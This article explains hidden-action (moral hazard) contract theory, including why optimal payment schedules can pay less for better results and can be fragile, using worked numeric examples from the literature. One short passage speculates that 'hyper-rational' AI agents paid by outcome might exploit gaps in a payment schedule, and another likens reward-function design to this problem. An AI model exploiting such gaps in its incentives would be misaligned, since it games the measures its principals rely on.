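# Why optimal hidden-action contracts can be non-monotone and fragile

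## The hidden-action problem and what an optimal contract is

A hidden-action problem, also called moral hazard, arises when one person pays another for work but cannot observe it. The payer sees only the result, which also depends on luck, so she cannot be sure how hard the other person worked. This is the central model of contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can design payments to influence what another party does. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel Prize for their work in the field. The party who designs the payments is the principal, and the party who chooses the hidden action and bears its cost is the agent. By custom, the principal is "she" and the agent is "he".

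If the principal knows what the agent can do, what each action costs him and how likely each action is to produce each result, she can calculate the payment schedule that leaves her with the most money on average. That schedule can pay the agent less for a better result. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives a case with six possible results in which the best schedule pays the agent about 3.93 for a result worth 5 and nothing for a result worth 5.2. A salesperson on that schedule would have a reason to hide or cancel an order. Yet the schedule is provably optimal within the model, in the sense that no other schedule earns the principal more on average.

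### Actions, outcomes and payments

The salesperson's company sells products with different profit margins, and he decides how much effort to put into selling each one. The company cannot observe his effort, but it can count the orders. His possible levels of effort are the actions, and the revenue from the orders is the outcome.

In general the agent has $n$ actions, and action $i$ costs him $c_i$, in money or the money equivalent of tedium. There are $m$ outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and outcome $j$ is worth $x_j$ to the principal. Action $i$ leads to outcome $j$ with probability $F_{ij}$. Both parties know all these numbers, but the principal never learns which action the agent took, so she cannot base payment on it. A contract is therefore a list of payments $t_1, \dots, t_m$, one for each outcome.

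The principal moves first and proposes the contract. The agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he picks an action and bears its cost, chance then settles the outcome, and the principal collects $x_j$ and pays him $t_j$. Two averages summarise what action $i$ means for the parties, the expected outcome and the expected payment:

$$R_i=\sum_j F_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad T_i=\sum_j F_{ij}\,t_j .$$

The agent's utility from action $i$ is $T_i-c_i$ and the principal's payoff is $R_i-T_i$. The payment cancels in their sum, $R_i-c_i$, which is the welfare of the action. So payments change welfare only by changing which action the agent chooses. For a given action, they only divide the welfare between the principal and the agent.

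For the agent to choose action $i$, the contract must satisfy an incentive constraint against every alternative $k$:

$$T_i-c_i \;\ge\; T_k-c_k .$$

The contract must also satisfy a participation constraint, which requires $T_i-c_i$ to be at least the agent's reservation utility, the amount he could get by refusing (usually set at zero). If one of his actions costs nothing and no payment is negative, this constraint holds automatically, since he can accept the contract, take that action and lose nothing. The optimal contract gives the principal the highest $R_i-T_i$ among all contracts that meet these constraints. It is optimal only for her, and only for the exact numbers used to calculate it.

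A principal who pays no more than she must will usually leave the agent indifferent between the action she wants and some other one. The standard convention is that he then chooses the action she wants. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defends this convention by arguing that a tiny change in the payments would make him strictly prefer that action. Carroll's textbook chapter *Contract Theory* (2021) gets the same effect by writing a recommended action into the contract.

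The convention can substantially affect the principal's profit, as an example from the 2026 introduction shows. Idleness costs the agent nothing and produces 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The optimal contract pays the agent 3 if the result is 7 and nothing otherwise. Under this contract, the agent gets 0.5 on average from either moderate or high effort, but the principal earns 3.5 on average if the agent chooses high effort and only 2.5 if the agent chooses moderate effort.

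### Why the payments need a floor

If payments are unrestricted and the agent cares only about his expected payoff, the hidden-action problem disappears. Let $W$ be the largest welfare that any action offers, and let the principal set $t_j=x_j-W$. The agent then keeps the whole result and pays the principal $W$ whatever the outcome. His expected utility from action $i$ is $R_i-c_i-W$, so he picks the action with the greatest welfare and ends up with zero, which is just enough for him to accept. Carroll shows that the principal cannot do better under any contract, because the two expected payoffs add up to at most $W$ and the agent will not accept less than zero.

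Economists call this selling the project to the agent. The agent's pay rises one for one with results, and the price can be calculated by hand. But the agent must be able to pay. Under this contract, a salesperson who had a bad year would owe his employer a large sum that he may not have, or that the law may forbid her to collect.

Two assumptions can rule out selling the project to the agent, and without at least one of them no odd-looking payment schedule would ever be needed. The first is limited liability, which sets a minimum payment, normally $t_j \ge 0$, so that money flows only from principal to agent. The second is risk aversion, which means the agent has a concave utility of money and dislikes even a fair gamble. The principal then gains by insuring him against bad luck, but insurance weakens his reason to work. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract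 Theory*, build a computational theory starting from limited liability with a risk-neutral agent, while much of the older economics assumes risk aversion.

### Two actions and two outcomes

The 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues contains an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent can coast at no cost, which produces a result worth 1, or work at a cost of 4/3, which produces a result worth 3. Welfare is $3-4/3=5/3$ if he works and 1 if he coasts.

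To get the agent to work, the principal needs $t_2-4/3 \ge t_1$, where $t_1$ is the payment for the low result and $t_2$ the payment for the high one. Raising $t_1$ only makes coasting more attractive, so she sets $t_1$ to zero and $t_2$ to 4/3, the lowest payment that gets him to work. She then keeps $3-4/3=5/3$. If she paid nothing and let him coast, she would keep only 1, so the bonus of 4/3 is optimal.

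Suppose she can only offer a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of the result. He works if $3\alpha - 4/3 \ge \alpha$, or $\alpha \ge 2/3$. At a share of 2/3, she keeps a third of 3, which is 1. At any smaller share he coasts, and she keeps at most 1. The best linear contract therefore earns her 1.

| Contract | Pay for 1 | Pay for 3 | Agent's action | Agent's utility | Principal's payoff |
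|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | 0 | coasts | 0 | 1 |
| Share of 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | works | 2/3 | 1 |
| Optimal contract | 0 | 4/3 | works | 0 | 5/3 |
| Sale for 5/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 | works | 0 | 5/3 |

The linear contract does worse because it would pay 2/3 for the result that the agent can produce without effort, and the reward for working has to beat that. The agent ends up with the whole gain from his work, 2/3. Paying him two-thirds of whatever exceeds 1 would reproduce the optimal contract. This weakens the case against commissions, since the shortfall comes from paying commission on guaranteed revenue. The example also qualifies a remark by Dütting and colleagues in the 2026 introduction that the optimal contract is linear with two outcomes, which holds when the lower outcome is worth nothing.

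Limited liability costs the principal nothing in this case, because only work produces a 3 and the result therefore reveals whether the agent worked. In their conference tutorial *Contract Theory*, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2019) solve the noisy version, where work brings the high result with probability $\pi$ and coasting brings it with a smaller probability $p$. The incentive constraint becomes $(\pi-p)(t_2-t_1)\ge c$. The cheapest solution is $t_1=0$ and $t_2=c/(\pi-p)$, and the expected payment is $c\,\pi/(\pi-p)$. This exceeds the cost of the work, $c$, whenever $p>0$.

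With $\pi=0.9$, $p=0.1$ and the other numbers unchanged, the bonus rises from 4/3 to 5/3. The expected payment is 1.5, so the principal keeps 1.3 of the expected result of 2.8. She would have made about 1.47 by selling the project. The difference goes to the agent, who earns more than his effort costs him because she cannot fine him for a low result.

Suppose next that the work costs 1.5 instead of 4/3. It is still worth doing, with welfare of 1.3 against 1.2 for coasting. But the principal would keep only about 1.11 if she paid enough to induce it, and she keeps 1.2 if she pays nothing. Her optimal contract is therefore to pay nothing, and the agent coasts even though working would produce more welfare.

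### Monotone, simple, interpretable, robust

Critics of optimal contracts and defenders of commissions both tend to make several arguments at once, so four properties need to be distinguished.

A contract is monotone if a better outcome never lowers the payment. The usual argument for requiring this, which *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) credits to the economist Robert Innes, is that a monotone contract gives the agent no reason to withhold or sabotage output. A contract is simple if a few numbers describe it; a commission needs only one. It is interpretable if someone can tell the agent why each payment is what it is. A long table with a separate rate for every product is not simple, but it can be interpretable if each rate follows the product's margin. A contract is robust to error if it still works reasonably well when the principal has misjudged a cost or a probability.

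A contract can have some of these properties and lack others. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen describe a setting in which one result can occur only if the agent works, and even then only rarely. Suppose the work costs the agent 1 and produces that result one time in ten. The principal can pay 10 for that result and nothing for any other, so the agent's average pay equals his cost. This contract is described by a single number and can be explained to the agent in one sentence. But if the rewarded result is a middling one, the contract is not monotone, since better results earn nothing. It is also not robust, because if the true chance is nine in a hundred, the agent's average pay drops to 0.9 and he stops working.

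Even a simple, monotone contract can fail if the principal slightly underestimates the agent's cost. Take the bonus of 4/3 in the two-outcome case, and suppose the work costs the agent 1.4 rather than 4/3. He coasts, and the principal's payoff falls from 5/3 to 1. He also coasts under the two-thirds commission, but there she still owes him 2/3 for the low result and keeps only 1/3. A bonus of 1.5 would have cost her 1/6 more than the exact optimum, but it would have kept him working at any cost up to 1.5.

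Commissions are robust to errors about the spread of results. Under a linear contract the expected payment is $\alpha R_i$, where $R_i$ is the expected result of effort level $i$, so a principal who has the averages right can be quite wrong about the rest of the distribution without affecting it. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) proves that a principal who knows only the expected result of each effort level, and judges contracts by their worst case, can do no better than a linear contract. This guarantee does not cover errors about the agent's cost of effort.

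### Who needs the answer

The theory is most obviously useful to people who write pay plans. Carroll adds investors who fund a founder, health insurers who want to protect customers without encouraging unnecessary procedures, and designers of the rating systems that online sellers depend on. The 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues adds buyers of AI services. A brand could pay for an AI marketing agent by the profit or audience engagement it brings in, whereas providers now mostly charge by the token (a small unit of text) or by subscription. In the 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues suggest that programmed agents may be "hyper-rational" in a way that people seldom are, which would make them more likely to exploit any gap in a payment schedule.

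People who write reward functions, which score a learning system's behaviour during training, have a related problem. They can score only what they can measure, and their measurements capture the behaviour they want imperfectly. The analogy is loose, because a system in training has no contract to refuse and no obvious cost of effort.

All of these users would have to supply the costs and probabilities that the model takes as given. Carroll thinks their estimates would usually be too inaccurate for an algorithm that computes the exact optimum to be of much practical use. He solves small models by hand for the insight their solutions give. The computer scientists answer that the exact optimum is easy to compute given those numbers, and that without it nobody can tell how much worse a simpler contract is.

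## Computing the exact optimum when actions can be listed

The principal has to decide which action she wants from the agent and what to pay for it. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) shows how to separate the two decisions. For each of the agent's actions, she finds the cheapest payments that would make him choose it. She then picks the action that leaves her the most after those payments.

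### One linear program per action

Suppose the principal wants action $i$. With the notation of the previous section, her cheapest payments solve this problem:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_j F_{ij}\,t_j \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_j F_{ij}\,t_j - c_i \;\ge\; \sum_j F_{kj}\,t_j - c_k \quad \text{for every other action } k, \\
& t_j \ge 0 \quad \text{for every outcome } j .
\end{aligned}
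$$

The probabilities and costs are known, so the only unknowns are the $m$ payments. The objective and constraints are linear in these payments, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It has $n-1$ incentive constraints, one for each alternative action. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) calls a solution a min-pay contract for action $i$. If the agent has no zero-cost action, the principal must also include the participation constraint.

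The outcome values $x_j$ do not appear in the program. They matter only in the second step, when the principal subtracts each action's minimum payment from its expected outcome $R_i$ and picks the action with the largest difference. Nothing in the calculation therefore makes her pay more for a better outcome.

In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues prove that the procedure agrees with the usual convention that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. Suppose the agent were indifferent between the chosen action and another that would leave the principal better off. The same payments would also induce the other action, so the program for that action would have found a contract at least that good for her, and she would have picked that action instead.

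The survey also notes that the running time grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. But the method can become impractical when the list of actions is long. A salesperson who can either push or ignore each of twenty products has $2^{20}$ possible actions, so the principal would have to solve about a million programs, each with about a million constraints.

### The original version, for a risk-averse agent

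Grossman and Hart studied the older form of the problem, in which the agent dislikes risk. If he values a payment $t$ at $u(t)$, with $u$ concave, the incentive constraints are no longer linear in the payments. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) explains how they got round this. The principal chooses the utility $v_j=u(t_j)$ that the agent gets after each outcome and pays him $h(v_j)$ to provide it, where $h$ is the inverse of $u$. She minimises $\sum_j F_{ij}\,h(v_j)$. The constraints are linear in the $v_j$, and the objective is convex because each further unit of utility costs her more than the one before. Any local minimum of a convex program is also global, so software can still solve it reliably.

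As an example, let $u(t)=\sqrt t$, so that $h(v)=v^2$. Working reduces the agent's utility by one unit and raises the probability of a high result from 1/4 to 3/4. His reservation utility is 1.

The incentive constraint is $(3/4-1/4)(v_2-v_1)\ge 1$, so $v_2$ must exceed $v_1$ by at least 2. The participation constraint is $v_1/4+3v_2/4-1\ge 1$. When both hold with equality, $v_1=0.5$ and $v_2=2.5$, so the payments are 0.25 and 6.25, and the expected payment is 4.75 when the agent works. If the principal could observe the agent's effort, she would pay him a flat 4. The extra 0.75 compensates him for bearing risk.

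In this version an optimal contract may not exist. Hart and Holmstrom report in *The theory of contracts* that Grossman and Hart gave conditions that guarantee one, and that a key condition keeps the outcome probabilities bounded away from zero. That condition is unnecessary when the agent is risk-neutral and payments cannot fall below zero. The principal's expected payment then cannot be negative, so the linear program that minimizes it has a solution if any payments satisfy its constraints.

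### Actions that no payment can induce

Sometimes no payments satisfy the constraints, so the principal cannot induce action $i$. Hermalin and Katz (1991) showed in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* that this happens exactly when some mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost.

Suppose a salesperson has three possible actions. Coasting costs him nothing and always brings the low result, full effort costs 4 and always brings the high result, and half-hearted effort costs 3 and brings either result with equal probability. Tossing a coin to decide between coasting and full effort would give him the same odds as half-hearted effort at an average cost of only 2. Under any contract, the coin toss therefore gives him the same expected pay as half-hearted effort at a lower cost. This means that coasting or full effort must be better for him than half-hearted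 effort, so he never chooses half-hearted effort.

The converse is less obvious. The 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues derives it from linear-programming duality, which implies that a set of linear inequalities has no solution only if some non-negative combination of them is contradictory. For the incentive constraints, a contradiction means that there are weights $\lambda_k\ge 0$ with

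$$\sum_{k\ne i}\lambda_k\,(F_{ij}-F_{kj})\le 0 \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_{k\ne i}\lambda_k\,(c_i-c_k)>0 .$$

Each action's probabilities sum to one, so the terms in the first inequality sum to zero over all outcomes. None of them is positive, so they must all be zero. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to one, they therefore describe a mixture of the other actions with exactly the outcome probabilities of action $i$. The second inequality means that this mixture costs the agent less than action $i$.

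This condition does not depend on limited liability. Adding the same amount to every payment does not change how the agent ranks the actions, so the principal can always raise a schedule until every payment meets the required minimum. Limited liability can therefore raise the cost of inducing an action, but it cannot prevent the principal from inducing it.

The match in probabilities also has to be exact. If the half-hearted effort had a one per cent chance of producing some third result that the other two actions never produce, the principal could induce that effort by paying 300 for that result and nothing for any other.

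### How many payments need to be positive

With $n$ actions, there is always an optimal contract with at most $n-1$ positive payments, however many outcomes there are. For example, if the agent has four possible actions and the principal can distinguish a thousand levels of revenue, the principal needs to reward at most three of those levels.

The proof in the 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues uses a standard fact about linear programs. If a program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the set of permitted payment schedules, and at a corner in $m$ dimensions at least $m$ independent constraints hold with equality. Only $n-1$ constraints are incentive constraints, so at least $m-n+1$ of the equalities must come from the floor, and each of those sets a payment to zero. If the principal has to add a participation constraint, one more payment can be positive.

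At least one optimal contract satisfies the bound, but others may not. Software that stops at a corner of the feasible set will return a schedule with a few isolated payments even when a smoother one costs the same.

### The six-outcome example

The 2018 paper also contains the example behind the odd schedule at the start of the previous section. In that example, the agent has four actions and there are six possible outcomes.

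| Action | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost | Expected outcome | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0125 | 2.0125 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 4.9875 | 2.9875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 5.0875 | 2.8875 |

Each action has the same probabilities as the one before it, shifted one outcome to the right. The expected outcome of action 3 is $\tfrac38(4.9)+\tfrac38(5)+\tfrac14(5.1)=4.9875$. Action 3 has the highest welfare. Action 4 raises the expected outcome by 0.1 but requires 0.2 more effort.

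The principal can induce any of the four actions because no mixture of the others has the same outcome probabilities. Only action 1 can produce an outcome of 1, and only action 4 can produce 5.2, so no mixture of other actions can imitate either one. For the same reason, a mixture that imitates action 2 or action 3 cannot include action 1 or action 4. Actions 2 and 3 could then only imitate each other, but their probabilities differ.

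**Action 1.** The agent chooses it if the principal pays nothing, and she keeps 2.0125.

**Action 2.** The principal pays 4 for a result of 5 and nothing otherwise. Action 2 produces a 5 a quarter of the time, so the agent receives 1 on average, which just covers his cost. Action 1 never produces a 5. Actions 3 and 4 each produce it with probability 3/8, which would bring him 1.5 on average, less than either costs. The principal keeps $3.5-1=2.5$ on average. She cannot induce action 2 for less, because the agent can take action 1 for free and will not accept an average payment below his cost.

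To induce **action 4**, the principal pays 8.8 for a result of 5.2 and nothing otherwise. Only action 4 can produce that result, and it does so a quarter of the time, so the agent's expected pay is 2.2, which again just covers his cost. The principal's expected profit is $5.0875-2.2=2.8875$.

This single top prize is one of several equally cheap contracts. Another is a flat bonus of 2.2 for any result of 5 or more. Action 4 always earns the bonus. Action 3 earns it with probability 5/8, for an expected payment of 1.375 against a cost of 2. Action 2 earns it with probability 1/4, for an expected payment of 0.55 against a cost of 1. Action 1 never earns it.

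**Action 3.** The principal must pay the agent more than his cost on average. If his average pay were exactly 2, his utility would be zero, so no other action could give him more than zero. She would then have to pay nothing for an outcome of 4.9, because action 1 sometimes produces it and costs him nothing. She could pay at most 4 for an outcome of 5, because otherwise he would profit from action 2.

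If she pays 4 for outcome 5, action 3 earns him 1.5 on average, so she would have to pay 2 for outcome 5.1 to raise that average to 2. But action 4 would then earn him $\tfrac38(4+2)=2.25$ at a cost of 2.2, and he would switch to it. Paying less than 4 for outcome 5 makes this worse, because each 1 she took off would require adding 1.5 to the payment for outcome 5.1.

She therefore has to solve the linear program. Action 3 never produces 1, 1.1 or 5.2, so paying for those outcomes could only help the alternatives, and $t_1=t_2=t_6=0$. The expected payment is $(3t_3+3t_4+2t_5)/8$. The constraint against action 1 is

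$$\tfrac18(3t_3+3t_4+2t_5)-2\;\ge\;\tfrac14 t_3 .$$

Multiplying it by 8 and collecting terms gives the first line below, and the other two follow in the same way:

$$
\begin{aligned}
t_3+3t_4+2t_5 &\ge 16 && \text{(against action 1)}\\
t_4+2t_5 &\ge 8 && \text{(against action 2)}\\
3t_3-t_5 &\ge -1.6 && \text{(against action 4)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose all three hold with equality. The third gives $t_5=3t_3+1.6$, and the second then gives $t_4=8-2t_5=4.8-6t_3$. Substituting both into the first leaves $17.6-11t_3=16$. The payments are

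$$t_3=\tfrac{8}{55}\approx 0.145,\qquad t_4=\tfrac{216}{55}\approx 3.927,\qquad t_5=\tfrac{112}{55}\approx 2.036 .$$

These are the paper's 0.15, 3.93 and 2.04 before rounding. The expected payment is $(24+648+224)/440=112/55$, or about 2.036, and the principal keeps $4.9875-2.0364=2.9511$.

No cheaper payments induce action 3, as a weighted sum of the three constraints shows. Multiplying them by 9/11, 6/11 and 8/11 and adding gives $3t_3+3t_4+2t_5$ on the left, which is eight times the expected payment, and $179.2/11\approx 16.29$ on the right. Every contract that induces action 3 therefore costs at least $16.29/8\approx 2.036$ on average. Positive payments for the three outcomes that now pay zero would enter the left-hand side with a minus sign, so they could only raise the cost.

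The multipliers are the solution of the dual, a companion linear program that finds the highest provable lower bound on the cost. Anyone given the schedule can check that it is optimal with this one addition, without solving anything. Because all three multipliers are positive, a contract that reaches the bound must satisfy all three constraints with equality, so the solution is unique.

The principal can now compare the four actions.

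| Action induced | Cheapest payments | Expected payment | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 2.0125 |
| 2 | 4 for 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.145 for 4.9, 3.927 for 5, 2.036 for 5.1 | 2.0364 | **2.9511** |
| 4 | 8.8 for 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.8875 |

Her optimal contract induces action 3. It beats the best contract for action 4 by about 0.064, or roughly two per cent.

Under the optimal contract, the agent's average pay for actions 1 to 4 is 2/55, 57/55, 112/55 and 123/55, and his costs are 0, 55/55, 110/55 and 121/55. Every action leaves him with 2/55, or about 0.036, so he is indifferent between all four, and even a tiny error in a cost or probability could change his choice. He takes action 3 only because of the tie-breaking convention. With the same payments, the principal would keep about 1.98 if he took action 1, 2.46 if he took action 2 and 2.85 if he took action 4.

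The schedule has three positive payments, the most that a case with four actions can require. The smallest, 0.145 for a result of 4.9, looks small enough to round to zero. But if the principal drops it, the third constraint caps the payment for 5.1 at 1.6, and the second then raises the payment for 5 to 4.8. Inducing action 3 now costs 2.2 on average and leaves her 2.7875, so she would do better to induce action 4.

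Without the floor on payments, the principal could fine the agent 2/3 for a result of 1 or 1.1 and pay him 2 for every other result. Actions 1, 2 and 3 would each leave him with zero and action 4 would leave him with −0.2, so by the usual tie-breaking convention he would take action 3. The principal would keep the full welfare of 2.9875, and the agent's pay would never fall as the result improved.

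## Reading the schedule: why pay can fall as results improve

The optimal schedule in the six-outcome example pays less for a result of 5.1 than for 5, and nothing for 5.2. These payments depend on how likely each result is under the action the principal wants, compared with the actions she wants to prevent, and not on what the result is worth to her. She should pay for a result that is common under the right action and rare under the wrong ones. Better results are usually better evidence of the right action, and pay then rises with results, but it can fall when a better result is weaker evidence.

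### Paying for evidence

Suppose the agent has only two actions. Coasting is free and produces outcome $j$ with probability $p^L_j$. Working costs him $c$ and produces outcome $j$ with probability $p^H_j$. If he is risk-neutral, he works as long as

$$\sum_j (p^H_j-p^L_j)\,t_j \;\ge\; c .$$

Each unit of payment for outcome $j$ costs the principal $p^H_j$ on average and adds $p^H_j-p^L_j$ to the agent's gain from working. The incentive she buys per unit of expected cost is therefore

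$$\frac{p^H_j-p^L_j}{p^H_j}=1-\frac{p^L_j}{p^H_j}.$$

A dollar of expected pay gives the agent the most incentive to work when it is paid for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio $p^H_j/p^L_j$, so the principal has no reason to pay for any other outcome. Dütting and colleagues prove that a single payment of $c/(p^H_j-p^L_j)$ for that outcome is optimal whenever she wants the agent to work.

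That outcome need not be the best one. A salesperson's best result might come from a windfall order, which arrives a quarter of the time whatever he does. If he coasts, the low, middle and high results have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If he works, they have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The likelihood ratios are 1/2, 2 and 1, so the principal pays $4c$ for the middle result and nothing for the high one, at an average cost of $2c$. If she insisted on paying at least as much for the high result, she would spend $3c$ on average for the same effort.

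A risk-averse agent would dislike such an all-or-nothing schedule, so the principal spreads the payments out. As before, $u(t)$ is his utility from a payment $t$, while $c$ now stands for the utility he loses by working. If she raises $t_j$ by a small amount, her expected cost rises by $p^H_j$ per unit. The agent's expected utility from working rises by $u'(t_j)\,p^H_j$, which helps her meet the participation constraint, and his gain from working rises by $u'(t_j)(p^H_j-p^L_j)$, which helps her meet the incentive constraint. Let $\lambda$ and $\mu$ be the multipliers on these two constraints, meaning the amounts she would save if each were slightly looser. At the optimum the cost equals the benefit:

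$$p^H_j=\lambda\,u'(t_j)\,p^H_j+\mu\,u'(t_j)\,(p^H_j-p^L_j).$$

Dividing by $u'(t_j)\,p^H_j$ gives the standard payment formula:

$$\frac{1}{u'(t_j)}=\lambda+\mu\left(1-\frac{p^L_j}{p^H_j}\right).$$

The left side is what the principal must spend to give the agent one more unit of utility at that outcome. It increases with the payment because $u$ is concave, so the principal pays more for outcomes with higher likelihood ratios. If she could observe the action, $\mu$ would be zero and she would pay a flat wage.

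Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, derives this formula and points out that, paradoxically, the principal pays as if she were inferring the agent's action from the result, even though she designed the contract to induce that action and so already knows it. She pays less for results that suggest coasting because he would coast if she didn't. Holmstrom also notes that a risk-neutral principal would offer the same payments if the outcome were only a signal of effort and her profit depended on effort in some other way.

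The same reasoning applies to any second measure, such as a customer survey. The principal should use it unless it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged once she knows the result. Economists trace this informativeness principle to Holmstrom (1979) and Shavell (1979). *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that the usual proofs assume either that the agent has only two actions or that the principal need only consider small changes in effort.

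### When a better result is weaker evidence

Dütting and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which working hard makes good results more likely, yet a risk-averse agent earns more for the worst result than for the middle one. The probabilities of the outcomes, from worst to best, are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) if the agent coasts and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) if the agent works. In their story, the market adopts a rival technology one time in three and sales collapse, however hard the agent has worked. Otherwise, work raises the chance of the best result from 1/2 to 3/4.

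To put numbers on this, let the agent's utility be $\ln t$, so that $1/u'(t)=t$. The formula then gives the payments directly:

$$t_1=\lambda,\qquad t_2=\lambda-\mu,\qquad t_3=\lambda+\tfrac{1}{3}\mu .$$

Suppose his alternative is a job that pays 100 for certain, and work costs him $\tfrac16\ln 3\approx 0.18$ in utility, so he would give up about a sixth of his pay to avoid it. The incentive constraint, $\tfrac16(\ln t_3-\ln t_2)\ge\tfrac16\ln 3$, binds, so $t_3=3t_2$ and $\mu=0.6\lambda$. The participation constraint then gives $\lambda\approx 127.7$.

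| Result | Probability if he coasts | Probability if he works | Optimal pay | Cheapest monotone pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1/3 | 1/3 | 127.7 | 69.3 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/6 | 51.1 | 69.3 |
| Best | 1/3 | 1/2 | 153.3 | 208.0 |
| Average when he works | | | 127.7 | 138.7 |

The worst result is equally likely whether the agent works or coasts, so the principal learns nothing about his effort from it. If she cut his pay for it, she would only expose him to the risk of a market collapse that he cannot prevent. The middle result is twice as likely if he coasts, so she cuts his pay for that result instead. A monotone contract could pay no more for the worst result than for the middle one, and it would cost her about 9 per cent more on average.

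This example requires a risk-averse agent. A risk-neutral agent does not need insurance, so with the same probabilities the principal would pay $6c$ for the best result and nothing for the others.

The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) rules out this kind of case. It holds if, for any two actions, the probability of an outcome under the costlier action divided by its probability under the other never falls as outcomes improve, leaving out outcomes that neither action can produce. In the example above, the ratios are 1, 1/2 and 3/2, so the property fails. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, credit a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom with interpreting the ratio in terms of statistical inference. With two actions, the payment formula shows that MLRP is exactly the condition that keeps a risk-averse agent's pay from falling as results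 improve.

Many textbook distributions have the property:

- With two outcomes, it holds whenever costlier actions succeed more often.
- It holds for the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts (the binomial distribution) if effort raises the chance of each success. Every additional success then multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same factor, which is greater than one.
- It holds for a normal distribution whose mean rises with effort, because the logarithm of the ratio is then a rising straight line.

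MLRP is stronger than first-order stochastic dominance, which requires only that more effort never lower the chance of reaching any given level. The three-outcome example satisfies dominance but violates MLRP. Mixing in an outside event can be enough to break MLRP. Dütting and colleagues show this by splitting their example into a market collapse and a normal market, each of which satisfies MLRP separately. A principal whose agent faces occasional crashes or windfalls should therefore check that MLRP holds before relying on it.

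### When the agent might work too hard

The six-outcome example satisfies MLRP. The likelihood ratio of action 3 to action 2, for instance, is 0 at a result of 1.1, 1 at 4.9, 1.5 at 5 and infinite at 5.1. The ratio never falls for any other pair of actions either. Pay drops because the contract must keep the agent from taking action 4.

If action 4 did not exist, the principal could induce action 3 by paying 8 for a result of 5.1 and nothing for any lower result. The agent would earn 2 on average, exactly his cost, and actions 1 and 2 would earn him nothing. Over the results he could produce, pay would never fall as results improved. But action 4 produces a result of 5.1 more often than action 3, so under the same contract it would earn him 3 on average at a cost of 2.2. He would switch to it, and the principal would keep only 2.0875.

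With more than two actions, the payment formula has one term for each alternative to the intended action $i$, as Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *G5212*, shows:

$$\frac{1}{u'(t_j)}=\lambda+\sum_{k\ne i}\mu_k\left(1-\frac{F_{kj}}{F_{ij}}\right).$$

The multiplier $\mu_k$ is positive only if the constraint against action $k$ binds. Under MLRP, the terms for actions that take less effort rise as the result improves, and the terms for actions that take more effort fall. If a constraint against an action that takes more effort binds, the sum can rise or fall.

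The risk-neutral version of the formula explains every positive payment in the six-outcome schedule. The sum must equal 1 wherever the principal pays, because the incentive value of a unit of expected payment there equals its cost. The multipliers are 9/11, 6/11 and 8/11, the same values used to prove the schedule optimal. The table shows how much a unit of expected payment contributes to deterring each alternative.

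| Result | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 3/11 | 0 | 8/11 | 1 |
| 5 | 9/11 | 2/11 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.1 | 9/11 | 6/11 | −4/11 | 1 |

A result of 5.1 is the best evidence that the agent did not take action 1 or 2, but paying for it makes action 4 more attractive. The principal pays 0.145 for a result of 4.9 because action 4 never produces it, even though it is only weak evidence against action 1 and no evidence against action 2. The most valuable result, 5.2, can come only from action 4, so it proves that the agent took the wrong action.

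Grossman and Hart had identified this mechanism in 1983 with an example in which a risk-averse agent chooses among three actions. The probabilities of the three possible outcomes are (2/3, 1/4, 1/12) under the first action, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) under the second and (1/12, 1/4, 2/3) under the third. MLRP holds, but the cheapest contract for the middle action pays 0, about 0.94 and about 0.77 for the three outcomes. Under this contract, the agent is indifferent between all three actions, including the one with the highest disutility.

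Monahan and Vemuri (1987), in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts*, found that this example is flawed because the principal would never want the middle action. The cheapest contracts for the three actions cost her 0.033, 0.571 and 0.743 on average. The middle action is therefore optimal only if moving from the first action to the middle one adds at least 0.538 to the expected result and moving from the middle one to the third adds at most 0.172. But with these probabilities, the first move can add at most 4/3 as much as the second, whatever the outcomes are worth. If the second move adds at most 0.172, the first adds at most about 0.23, which is less than the required 0.538.

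Monahan and Vemuri then proved that with three outcomes and a risk-averse agent, MLRP alone guarantees that the optimal contract is monotone. They conjectured that the same holds for any finite number of outcomes. The six-outcome example does not strictly refute this conjecture, because their model excludes risk-neutral agents and zero probabilities, and the example has both. But it avoids the flaw they found, because the principal actually prefers action 3. Thirty years later, Ke and Ryan still cited Grossman and Hart's example as a valid counterexample.

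### Conditions that make pay rise

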